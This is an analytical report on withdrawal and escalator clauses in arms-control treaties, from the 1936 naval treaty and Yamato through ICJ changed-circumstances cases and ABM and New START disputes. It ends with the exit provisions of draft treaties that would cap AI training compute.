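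Hull gave way in mid-March. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he still thought the legal position "less vulnerable" under Article 26, but he agreed to use Article 25 if the other parties did. He also proposed wording for the notifications, in which the parties would justify departing from the limits by saying that Japan's refusal to give information left them no alternative but to accept the reports.

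The British note, published on 1 April with a similar American one, reversed the order and gave as its reason the reports that Japan was building or had authorised battleships above the limits. It gave Japan's refusal as the explanation for why Britain had "no alternative" but to regard the reports as substantially correct. The British version was legally sounder because it based the departure on a ship, as Article 25 required. But both versions lowered the standard of proof, because the article referred to a ship that another country had authorised or built, and the parties acted on reports that Japan would not deny.

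Nobody was likely to challenge this reading. Japan had not signed the treaty and so had no rights under it. France declined to invoke the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons, but the British and American notifications would free every party after three months, whether or not it had invoked the clause itself.

### From no limit to 45,000 tons

The British had asked the Americans in February to do nothing until the three governments had exchanged views, according to an earlier telegram from Johnson. Hull agreed to joint action but warned in March that the United States might act alone if the others dragged out the talks.

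Formal consultation opened in London on 12 April. Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that the French wanted a new limit as soon as possible. They feared that without one the continental powers would build larger battleships and then larger ships of other types. Lord Chatfield, the head of the British navy, said that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. He was also under pressure from the House of Commons and from agreements that required Britain to announce a definite programme to Germany and the Soviet Union.

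Britain argued for a limit of about 40,000 tons because of the size of its docks, though its chief designer thought it could accept 43,000. Navy General Board reports that a ship more than 110 feet wide could not use the navy's docks at home, and a British ship of 45,000 tons would probably have needed to be wider. The Americans wanted at least 45,000 tons because their navy had decided that its latest 35,000-ton design was too slow, and its first sketches of a faster battleship came to just over 49,000.

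On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol that set the limit at 45,000 tons and left the maximum gun calibre at 16 inches, although the American notification had covered guns as well. Alfred Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the navy, told the Commons that the new limit was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the three governments could agree on. According to Hansard, he also said that Britain did not intend "for the present" to build any battleship above 40,000 tons, and that he hoped other European navies would do the same.

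Britain signed a matching protocol with Germany the same day (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Anglo-German Agreement of 17 July 1937*, 1938) and another with the Soviet Union on 6 July. Italy joined the main protocol in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938). By then, suspicion of Japan had led to a higher limit for every large navy in Europe.

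Consultation had some effect on the United States, the most ambitious of the parties, which in March had refused to accept any limit. But the Americans did not give up much by agreeing to 45,000 tons, because that was roughly the largest ship they could use. Their navy wanted ships that could move quickly between the Atlantic and the Pacific, and the locks of the Panama Canal were 110 feet wide. The new Iowa class used the full 45,000 tons and was just narrow enough to pass.

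### What Japan was building

Japan had laid the keel of the battleship Yamato at Kure on 4 November 1937, three months before the notes. It laid the keel of her sister ship, Musashi, on 29 March 1938, days before the British and Americans published their notifications. Naval historians usually put the ships' standard displacement at about 64,000 tons. Navy General Board gives more than 69,000, which probably includes some fuel that standard displacement leaves out.

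| | Standard displacement (tons) | Largest gun (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit before 30 June 1938 | 35,000 | 16 |
| British and American estimate of the Japanese ships | at least 43,000 | uncertain |
| Treaty limit from 30 June 1938 | 45,000 | 16 |
| Limit Britain set for itself | 40,000 | 16 |
| Yamato | about 64,000 | 18.1 |

The British and Americans were right that Japan was building battleships over the treaty limit, but they thought the ships were only about a quarter over it. Raising the limit to 45,000 tons therefore seemed slightly more than enough to match them. The ships were actually more than 80% over the old limit and more than 40% over the new one.

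Japan also misled the public about the order of events. In early April, after Japan had laid the keels of both its oversized battleships, Japanese naval circles said the country would have to change its plans and build bigger ships if the Western powers built any above 35,000 tons.

Better intelligence might not have produced a higher limit, because the docks and the canal would have been just as narrow. The United States did later design the Montana class, which would have displaced about 60,000 tons and been too wide for the canal's existing locks, but it cancelled the ships in 1943 before building began on any.

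The parties also failed to notice oversized battleships in Europe. Germany's Bismarck and Italy's new battleships exceeded 40,000 tons, although both countries reported 35,000. France had said that it would invoke the clause if another European power exceeded the limit, and two already had. The protocol of June 1938 happened to bring all of these ships within the rules.

### Did Article 25 do its job?

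Because of Article 25, Britain and the United States did not have to choose between obeying a limit that Japan was ignoring and leaving the treaty. They raised the battleship limit by 29%, kept the limits on carriers and submarines, and continued to tell each other what they were building. Without Article 25, the United States would probably not have kept to 35,000 tons for long. The New York Times correspondent reported in February that the United States would escalate regardless of what Britain and France decided.

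The best defence of acting on thin evidence is that the response was modest, since it is reasonable to require less proof for a step that does less damage if it is wrong. If Japan had turned out to be building nothing unusual, the parties would have had permission to build larger ships that they did not need, but they would still have had a treaty. If they had left the treaty on the same mistaken belief, they would have lost the exchange of information and every other limit as well.

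That defence has limits. If Japan had not been building oversized battleships, the parties' larger ships would have given it a reason to start, as it had warned in its reply. The parties also could not easily have reversed their decision. Article 24, which let a party at war suspend its obligations, required the parties to consult after the war on when to restore them. Article 25 had no such requirement, so a departure lasted for the remaining period of the treaty, even if the reports behind it proved false.

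Article 25 also gave Japan no reason to stop, because it allowed the parties to respond to an outsider's ship but did not provide for offering the outsider anything. The British government did not seem eager to make an offer either. On the day of the protocol, an MP asked Duff Cooper whether Britain would open talks with Japan. He replied that Britain was always ready to discuss the matter, but he would not say whether it would take the initiative.

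There is some merit to the argument that Article 25 mainly gave legal cover to ships the American navy already wanted, as there was to the similar argument about the ABM Treaty. The navy was considering faster and larger battleships by late 1937, and Roosevelt asked Congress for rearmament on 28 January 1938, before the notes went to Tokyo. But American designers wanted extra speed partly because of the Japanese fleet, so it is hard to separate the navy's existing plans from its response to Japan. And in 1938, unlike in 2001, the legal route led to a negotiation in which the Americans accepted a limit.

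### How much did the approach of war matter?

Raising the limit did not calm the competition because war was approaching, and no clause about the size of battleships could have removed countries' reasons for building up their forces. Japan had been fighting in China since July 1937. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, while the three governments were still discussing the wording of their notifications. In his January message, Roosevelt justified rearmament by pointing to the build-up of other countries' armies and navies.

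War also cut short the new limit. Hitler renounced the naval agreement with Britain in April 1939, and that summer Germany laid down two battleships designed for more than 50,000 tons. Britain laid down Lion and Temeraire, of about 40,550 tons, in mid-1939, but stopped work after war broke out and never finished them. Article 24 entitled Britain and France to suspend any part of the treaty from September 1939.

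Japan's navy began designing the Yamato in 1934, before the war in China, so the war does not explain why Japan built her. The navy chose such a large ship partly because the Americans could not match her without building ships too wide for the Panama Canal. Japan had decided to exceed the limit while it was still a party to the Washington Treaty, so a better escalator clause would probably not have changed that decision.

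The threat of war was only part of the reason the parties lowered the standard of proof. It made them impatient, and Hull complained repeatedly that the talks must not drag on. But the underlying problem was that Article 25 required evidence about a ship in a foreign yard, and the treaty gave the parties no way to get it. Japan hid the Yamato and the Musashi behind screens and fences. Even without the threat of war, the parties would have had to either wait for proof that might never come or treat Japan's silence as proof.

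The three-month wait made little difference, since a battleship took three to five years to build. The Yamato entered service in December 1941. The Iowa, the first battleship built to the new American limit, entered service in February 1943, almost two months after the treaty had expired.

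## What can states do instead of leaving when technology overtakes a treaty?

The naval treaty of 1936 had an escalator clause, but most arms control treaties do not. A state that finds its treaty out of date can argue under general treaty law that circumstances have changed fundamentally. Iceland and Hungary both tried this before the International Court of Justice on technical or scientific grounds, and both lost. Governments have done better by reinterpreting a treaty's text, negotiating clarifications, revising it at scheduled conferences and bringing new weapons under its existing limits. Scheduled conferences and procedures for new weapons have worked better than the other two, partly because the parties agreed on them before anyone knew whom they would help.

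### The rule on changed circumstances

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state end or suspend a treaty over a fundamental change of circumstances, if the change meets the conditions that Kirgis considered for the ABM Treaty. A rival's new weapon usually alters the circumstances that existed when the parties signed, though a slightly faster model of an old missile would probably not count as a fundamental change. A state will find it harder to show that the parties did not foresee the weapon and that its absence was an essential basis of their consent. The change must also radically transform the extent of the obligations that the parties still have to perform.

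A new weapon usually makes a promise more dangerous to keep without changing what the state promised, so it tends not to meet the last condition. A limit of 100 interceptors means the same thing after a rival invents a better missile. Kirgis pointed out that the French text has *portée* where the English has "extent", and that *portée* could also mean "impact". A rival's invention can increase the impact of a limit. The court has taken a position somewhere between these two readings, requiring the burden to grow until performance is "essentially different" from what the state undertook.

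Article 62 also bars a state from relying on a change that its own breach caused, so a government cannot build a banned weapon and then cite its rivals' response as the changed circumstance.

Kulaga (2019), in *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?*, traces an older version of the rule, under which a treaty stopped binding a state whose vital interests it endangered. This test resembles the "supreme interests" test in the withdrawal clause. Critics such as Hersch Lauterpacht feared that states would judge their own vital interests and drop any treaty they disliked. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention, therefore wanted an "objective rule of law". A state that invokes Article 62 must notify the other parties, and if they object and twelve months pass without a settlement, any of them can start a conciliation procedure. Article 62 does not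 let a state be the judge in its own case, but a withdrawal clause largely does, because the parties have agreed to it.

### Iceland and fishing techniques

Iceland and Britain settled a fishing dispute in March 1961 by exchanging notes. Britain accepted an exclusive Icelandic fishing zone of 12 nautical miles. Iceland said it would keep working to extend the zone, promised six months' notice of any extension, and agreed that either country could take a dispute over an extension to the International Court of Justice. In 1971 Iceland announced that it would extend the zone over its continental shelf, later setting the limit at 50 miles, and Britain took the dispute to the court.

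Iceland refused to appear. In letters and official publications, it argued that the 1961 notes no longer applied because fishing fleets could catch far more than before, which endangered a nation that depended on fish. Britain replied that although each trawler had become more efficient, fewer now fished off Iceland, and the yearly catch of bottom-living fish had changed little since 1960.

The International Court of Justice (1973) left the disagreement about the fish undecided. It held that new fishing techniques might matter later, when it considered whether the larger zone was lawful, but could not affect Iceland's promise to let the court settle the question. The two countries had made the promise with exactly this kind of dispute in mind, and the promise "remained precisely what it was in 1961". The judges also thought it unfair for Iceland to stop keeping its side of the agreement after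 Britain had recognised the 12-mile zone and withdrawn its trawlers from it.

The court did not rule out technical progress as a fundamental change, but a state has to show that the progress transformed the particular obligation it wants to escape. In arms control, a new guidance system might undermine a limit on missile numbers, but it would hardly affect a duty to admit inspectors.

Iceland prevailed in the dispute even though it lost the case. Its patrol boats cut the nets of British trawlers, and in November 1973 Britain accepted limits on its catch inside the 50-mile zone. Iceland extended its claim to 200 miles in 1975, and Britain gave way the following year. By then many other coastal states were claiming similar zones, so the law was moving in Iceland's direction anyway.

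### Hungary and environmental knowledge

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams, locks and power stations on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo on the Czechoslovak side and Nagymaros on the Hungarian side. The project met intense criticism in Hungary over its effects on nature and Budapest's drinking water. The government suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989, abandoned it that October, and in May 1992 gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty.

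The treaty had no withdrawal clause, so Hungary could rely only on the general grounds for ending a treaty. It argued, among other things, that circumstances had changed fundamentally because Communist rule had ended, the project was less profitable than expected, and scientists knew more about the damage such dams do.

In the *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice rejected all of Hungary's grounds for ending the treaty. On changed circumstances, it held that the developments Hungary cited would not radically transform the remaining obligations. It also did not consider advances in environmental knowledge "completely unforeseen". The parties had promised in 1977 to protect nature and water quality, in articles that left room to apply new knowledge as it arrived. Kulaga notes that the court added that states could plead changed circumstances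 only in exceptional cases.

Hungary's argument from necessity would not have ended the treaty even if the facts had supported it. The court said that necessity can excuse a state for not performing a treaty, but the duty to comply returns as soon as the emergency ends.

Czechoslovakia did not leave the treaty either. The court thought Czechoslovakia could have ended the treaty over Hungary's breach, but that would not have finished the dams. Instead, it built a smaller scheme on its own territory and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the river. Slovakia, which inherited the dispute, defended this as a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that a state may take to make a wrongdoer comply. The court found the diversion disproportionate because it took far too much water. A state can therefore stay in a treaty and retaliate against a rival's breach, but the retaliation must be proportionate.

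The International Court of Justice ruled that the 1977 treaty was still in force, although neither Hungary nor Slovakia was carrying it out as written. It told them to negotiate and to look "afresh" at the environmental effects of the Gabčíkovo plant, according to its press release on the judgment, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). Twenty years later they had still not agreed on how to do this.

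### Why expected progress rarely counts as unforeseen

Governments that limit a technology nearly always know that it will improve. Even if their treaty doesn't mention future improvements, a rival can argue that everyone expected them. If the treaty provides for improvements, as the one between Hungary and Czechoslovakia did, the provision proves that the parties foresaw them. A treaty with a good procedure for new technology is therefore harder to leave under Article 62 than one without.

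In 2019, as Britain was leaving the European Union, its attorney general, Geoffrey Cox, suggested that it might one day use a fundamental change of circumstances to escape an arrangement for Northern Ireland. Kulaga quotes a description of this doctrine as "a car that has never left the garage" and reports that critics objected to calling a change unforeseen when the government had discussed it before signing.

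The best counter-argument is that parties can foresee a kind of progress without foreseeing its scale. The signatories of the ABM Treaty expected better interceptors, but they might fairly have called a perfect missile shield unforeseen. The court's phrase "completely unforeseen" leaves little room for this distinction, though the court has never had to rule on a sudden technical advance. A state that won this point would still have to show that the advance had transformed its obligations.

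### Reinterpretation: the ABM Treaty in 1985

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative, to defend the United States against missiles. Its planners wanted weapons in space, including some based on technology that did not yet exist. The ABM Treaty banned developing or testing space-based defences. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the ban did not cover defences based on new technology.

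The argument depended on Article II of the treaty, which defines a missile defence system as a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. On the traditional reading, the list gives only the examples that existed in 1972, so a laser that destroys missiles is also a missile defence and the treaty bans it in space. On the new reading, the list is complete and a laser is outside the ban.

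Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supported the new reading with Agreed Statement D, which the parties attached to the treaty. It provides that if defences based on "other physical principles" appear, the parties will discuss specific limits on them. Sofaer argued that this statement would be unnecessary if the treaty already covered all future systems.

Supporters of the traditional reading replied, with good reason, that Agreed Statement D was needed for defences on land. The treaty let each side keep a few fixed defences there, and without the statement a party might have put lasers at those sites and claimed that the limits on interceptors and radars didn't cover them. The statement prevented this by requiring the parties to agree on limits first. It added nothing for space, because Article V already banned every kind of defence there.

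De Tar (1988), in the law review comment *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, accepted that the new reading was plausible on the treaty's wording alone. But he thought it made little sense for the parties to ban the defences of 1972 and allow all later ones, when the treaty's purpose was to keep both countries open to retaliation. He cited Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, who said that the United States would not have accepted a treaty that let either side deploy a defence merely because it used different components. The traditional reading is stronger because it gives effect to every part of the text.

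The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, and it thought the administration was now changing the terms. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the ratification debates and the negotiating record and rejected the new reading in 1987. That year Congress restricted spending on tests that would have relied on it. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added a condition that the United States would interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had understood it at the time.

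The administration had promised from the start to keep following the traditional reading in practice, while insisting that the new one was legally correct. But according to De Tar, its negotiating position from July 1986 relied on a programme that only the new reading would have allowed. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading.

The new reading would have brought little benefit at the time. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel concluded that scientists needed at least ten more years of research to judge whether such defences could work. One of its reviewers, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, said the traditional reading did not seriously restrict a sound research programme.

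Reinterpreting a treaty is the fastest method because a government needs neither notice nor its rival's consent, and doesn't have to name an extraordinary event as a withdrawing state must. That also makes it the easiest method to abuse. In this case it fell to Congress to restrain the administration, because the treaty had no court and the Soviet Union could only protest. A government with a compliant parliament would have met much less resistance.

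### Clarification: the 1997 agreements

Technology can also make a treaty unclear by blurring a distinction that was obvious when the parties drew it. The ABM Treaty limited defences against strategic missiles, meaning those that could strike the other superpower's territory. It left the parties free to defend their troops against shorter-range missiles, and in 1972 the two kinds of defence overlapped little.

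The Gulf War of 1991 made defences against shorter-range missiles a priority. *Legal Implications of United States Ballistic Missile Defense Systems* (Sorge, 1995), a thesis by an American air force lawyer, reports that Iraq fired almost 90 missiles at Israeli cities and coalition forces, including one that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. Iraq had extended the range of its Scuds to about 600 kilometres by lengthening their fuel tanks and cutting their payload. Longer-range missiles fly faster and take faster interceptors to stop, and an interceptor that could stop a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres might also stop some intercontinental ones.

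Negotiations began in 1993 in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's standing commission. In September 1997 the United States signed two agreed statements with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Both prohibited testing shorter-range defences against any target that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or farther than 3,500 kilometres. An intercontinental warhead travels at about 7 kilometres per second, about 2 kilometres per second above the limit. The parties limited the targets because each side could observe the other's flight tests but could only guess at an interceptor's best performance.

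The parties accepted an interceptor as legal if it flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second and its owner observed the test limits. They could not agree on a similar assurance for faster interceptors, so each side remained responsible for judging whether its own were legal. The agreement was therefore clearest about the defences that worried Russia least. The statements also banned space-based interceptors for shorter-range defence.

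The Russian parliament approved the agreements in 2000, but they never entered into force. President Bill Clinton did not send them to the Senate, where the Republican majority opposed the ABM Treaty and would probably have rejected them. Ratification would probably not have kept the United States in the treaty, since the agreements did not allow the national missile defence that President George W. Bush wanted.

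Clarification is slow because it needs the rival's consent and, in a democracy, may need the legislature's too. The talks on these agreements took nearly four years, and by the time they ended, the American debate had shifted from protecting troops to protecting the whole country. Clarification is harder to abuse than reinterpretation because both sides have to accept the new line, although a party can use the talks to delay a rival's programme.

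### Scheduled revision: naval conferences and biological weapons

The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty planned for technical change from the beginning. Article XXI of the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), printed in the Foreign Relations of the United States series, let a power call the others to a conference if it thought a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security. The article also required the United States to arrange a conference eight years after the treaty entered into force, "in view of possible technical and scientific developments", whether or not any power had proved a threat.

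The treaty entered into force in August 1923, so the conference was due in 1931. The five powers met early, in London in January 1930, and dealt with the same questions. One was a gap in the definition of an aircraft carrier. The 1922 treaty counted only carriers above 10,000 tons, and Japan had just started building the Ryujo, designed at about 8,000 tons. The powers changed the definition to cover carriers of any size. They also postponed building replacement battleships until the end of 1936 and limited the size of submarines.

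A fixed conference date ensures that the parties meet, but they may still fail to agree. The 1930 agreement angered many Japanese naval officers, who thought their government had accepted too few large cruisers. Their anger strengthened the faction that later pressed for leaving the naval treaties. At the next London conference, Japan demanded equal numbers and walked out.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also provides for reviews. Under Article XII, the parties were to hold a conference five years after the convention entered into force and take new scientific and technological developments into account. They first met in 1980 and have usually met every five or six years since. In 1986, when genetic engineering was new, they confirmed that the convention covered artificially created organisms as well as natural ones.

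That decision was easy because the convention bans biological agents of any origin that have no peaceful justification. It defines the banned weapons by purpose instead of listing types, so it automatically covers weapons made with new techniques. If the ABM Treaty had defined missile defences without the words "currently consisting of", the American lawyers of 1985 would have had a much weaker argument.

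Reviews do not detect cheating, however. The Soviet Union took part in the early conferences while its scientists secretly developed biological weapons, some with the genetic techniques that the parties were discussing. The reviews are also infrequent and need consensus. In 2022 the parties agreed to work on a permanent body for assessing new science, but they had not created one by the end of 2024. No party has left the convention, though this is probably due more to its broad ban than to its reviews.

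### Bringing new weapons inside: New START

New START allowed modernisation and provided for weapons that neither side had yet deployed. Under Article V, a party that believed a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging could raise the matter in the treaty's commission. The other party had to discuss it but could deploy the weapon while the talks continued.

New START limited intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. It defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path, like a thrown stone, for most of its flight. Avangard, the gliding warhead that Russia announced in 2018, does not follow such a path. But Russia mounted it on an older type of missile that already counted under the treaty, and accepted that the treaty covered the two together. American inspectors saw the first ones in November 2019, and Russia put them on duty the next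 month. Russia also accepted that Sarmat, its new heavy missile, would count once it entered service.

Russia, however, maintained that Poseidon, an underwater drone, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, fell outside the treaty because they were neither ballistic missiles nor bombers. It took the same view of Kinzhal, a missile launched from a fighter aircraft. American officials wanted to discuss these weapons because some could reach the United States. Russia's reading of the definitions was reasonable, but Article V existed for weapons that did not fit them.

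The United States and Russia never settled whether New START covered Russia's Poseidon torpedo and Burevestnik cruise missile. The treaty's consultative commission last met in October 2021. Neither weapon appears to have been in regular service when Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, so the procedure was never tested in the hardest case, when a disputed weapon is already deployed.

### Which alternatives prevented an exit?

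| Method | Case | Time taken | Rival's consent | Main risk of abuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | ABM Treaty, 1985 | Immediate | Not needed | A party rewrites its own obligations | Congress blocked its use; Clinton dropped it in 1993 |
| Clarification | ABM Treaty, 1997 | Nearly four years | Needed | A party prolongs the talks to delay a rival | Never in force; the United States left in 2002 |
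| Scheduled revision | Washington Treaty, 1930 | Six and a half years after entry into force | Needed for any change | A party refuses changes that would bind it | Closed the carrier gap; Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| New weapons procedure | New START, 2018–19 | About 20 months for Avangard | Needed if the weapon falls outside existing definitions | The owner denies that the weapon is covered | Avangard included; other systems unresolved |

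No case proves that one of these methods stopped a government from leaving. The London conference of 1930 comes fairly close, because it kept all five naval powers in the Washington Treaty and fixed a gap that would have become a serious grievance as Japan built more small carriers. But no power was threatening to leave at the time. Including Avangard in New START removed one American objection to the treaty, which the two countries extended in 2021, though the Biden administration would probably have wanted to extend it anyway.

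The 1997 agreements and Clinton's proposed amendment for Alaska both failed before the United States left the ABM Treaty. The amendment was the greater loss because it would have allowed a limited national defence. But by 2001 Washington seemed unwilling to accept any limits, and no procedure could have overcome that.

States could agree more easily to count a new weapon when it resembled one that the treaty already limited. Russia gave up little by accepting that Avangard counted, because the missile that carried it was already counted. It would have given up much more by counting Poseidon, because each drone might then have taken the place of a missile under the treaty's limits.

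Whether a state may deploy a new weapon before the parties agree on it also affects which side has reason to leave. On the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, a party could not deploy a new kind of defence until both sides had agreed on limits, so delay hurt the state with the new technology and gave it a reason to leave. Under New START, a state could deploy a new weapon while the commission discussed it, so delay hurt the other state, which had to accept the weapon or leave the treaty.

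## What do draft AI treaties say about leaving?

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force limited the training of AI models. But researchers have drafted such treaties, with withdrawal clauses that reuse the wording of arms control treaties about extraordinary events and supreme interests. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), requires a state to give 12 months' notice and surrender its AI chips before withdrawing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice and no surrender of chips. The book's draft is meant to stop a departing state from building dangerous AI, whereas Finke worries more about a state that never signed.

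### Where negotiations stood in December 2026

The United States and China lead in AI, so a limit on training would have little effect without them. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Beijing confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which commit the governments only to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to also cover sharing testing methods.

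Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that neither government put this in a written statement, so neither has a text to withdraw from. Trump told a reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Three days before the summit, his government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

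Other governments have gone no further. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is about protecting sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). The UN General Assembly planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to build support for a wider dialogue in May 2027 (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*).

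In the United States, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. On 3 December they promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House. The lawyer Tam, in *United States*, notes that bills in Congress would require audits and shutdown mechanisms but have not become law. California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois have also passed laws. None of these laws caps training compute. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which a company takes on extra duties but may still train its model.

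*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States and China might reach a cap on AI training in stages. In the first stage they would issue joint declarations and make limited disclosures. In the second they would set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about large training runs. In the third they would negotiate a ban on training above a limit and test ways of verifying it, and the ban would take effect in the fourth. The two countries have completed parts of the first two stages, but they have not begun to disclose their chips or training runs.

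### The exit clause of a treaty already signed

One AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, does have signatories. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. Its parties promise to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they and their companies use AI.

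Article 35 lets a party denounce the convention at any time by notifying the Council's secretary general. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the secretary general received the notice. A notice received on 10 January, for example, would take effect on 1 May. The state does not have to give a reason, cite an extraordinary event or meet any other condition.

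Such a loose withdrawal clause suits the convention because a state that feared a rival's AI would gain no military advantage by leaving. The convention does not limit chips or training compute, and Article 3 exempts activities that protect a party's national security. This makes it a poor model for a treaty with a compute cap.

### Twelve months' notice, and no chips

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods. The treaty draft published with the book would therefore ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Some models that already existed in 2025 had used more than that. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times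 the limit. A new International Superintelligence Agency would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Under the withdrawal clause, *Article XV*, each party judges for itself whether extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, which is the standard test. Unlike the ABM Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft doesn't require a withdrawing party to state those events. The omission probably matters little, since Ahlström found that the duty had restrained neither the United States nor North Korea, but a statement does give the other parties something specific to dispute.

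After giving notice, the departing state has 12 months to satisfy the agency that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send all its monitored chip clusters abroad, to a place the agency approves, or disable them permanently. It must do the same with other assets that could help to build superintelligence, such as equipment for making advanced computer chips. The draft counts a chip as advanced if it is made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. Manufacturers had 28-nanometre technology by 2011 and still use it to make chips for cars and household electronics. Read literally, the article would make a departing state dismantle much of its electronics industry.

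Even then, the other parties could take "protective actions" against the state, ranging from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, kept these terms almost unchanged in their research version of the draft. They fear that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others would follow, so they think the agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal". A year gives the departing state time to dismantle its equipment under supervision. Its cooperation also reduces the risk that the others will attack it, because they can see that it no longer has the means to build superintelligence.

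The dismantling would affect a departing state for much longer than the 12 months. Elsewhere in the paper, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Article XV would put a single departing state in a similar position. In the earlier breakout example, A gained its lead because it needed only two months to build a weapon, whereas a state that had given up its chips and factories might need years to rebuild them.

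The drafters cite the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent for a year's notice, but that treaty lets a state leave without giving any reason. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) is a closer precedent, because it combines 12 months' notice with the test of extraordinary events. No state that has nuclear weapons has joined it, so its withdrawal clause has never bound a major power. The drafters acknowledge that the duty to disarm before leaving goes further than anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

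They also list stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that let either country permanently shut down the other's. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or the parties could put their main data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party left. Any of these would make withdrawal almost pointless. But either side could also use a shutdown switch as a weapon in a crisis unrelated to the treaty, and each might fear that the other would use it first.

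The research version also changes who would supervise a departure. In the book's draft, a council of 15 states decides most matters by majority. In the research version, the council starts with only the United States and China, and it approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) by consensus. If it approved the destination of surrendered chips in the same way, either country could give notice and then veto every proposal, because it would remain on the council until it left. The only option would then be to disable the chips at home, and the departing country could refuse inspections meant to confirm that it had done so. The clause would therefore be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries it is most important to bind.

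The introduction to the book's draft says that its writers are not policymakers and are "not well-versed in international law". A co-author of the agreement told a reader that the withdrawal terms would be heavily negotiated, and expressed little confidence in them.

### Four months' notice

Finke's paper, written for a workshop at a machine learning conference in July 2026, assumes a more pessimistic scenario. In it, NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the training compute of any one model, but some states outside the agreement could still develop advanced AI. The parties cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

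Finke bases the notice period on what would make a party want to leave. In the case he finds most representative, a state outside the agreement that had been far behind acquires enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The notice period should be short enough to free the parties in time to stay ahead. Finke takes building times from the research group Epoch AI. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, takes 12 months. The fastest anyone has built a data centre for advanced AI is about four months, and he chooses the shorter figure.

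Suppose that the outsider, C, starts building on 1 January and finishes on 1 May, and that A is a party to the treaty.

- With four months' notice, A can announce its exit on 1 January and train above the cap from 1 May, the day C's data centre opens.
- With 12 months' notice, A has to wait until the following 1 January. C has had eight months in which to train whatever it likes.

If A discovers the construction two months late, it is two months behind even with the shorter period. Finke's scenario allows for some delay, because A would start with better models and more experience than C. A 12-month notice period would be short enough only if C also needed 12 months to build.

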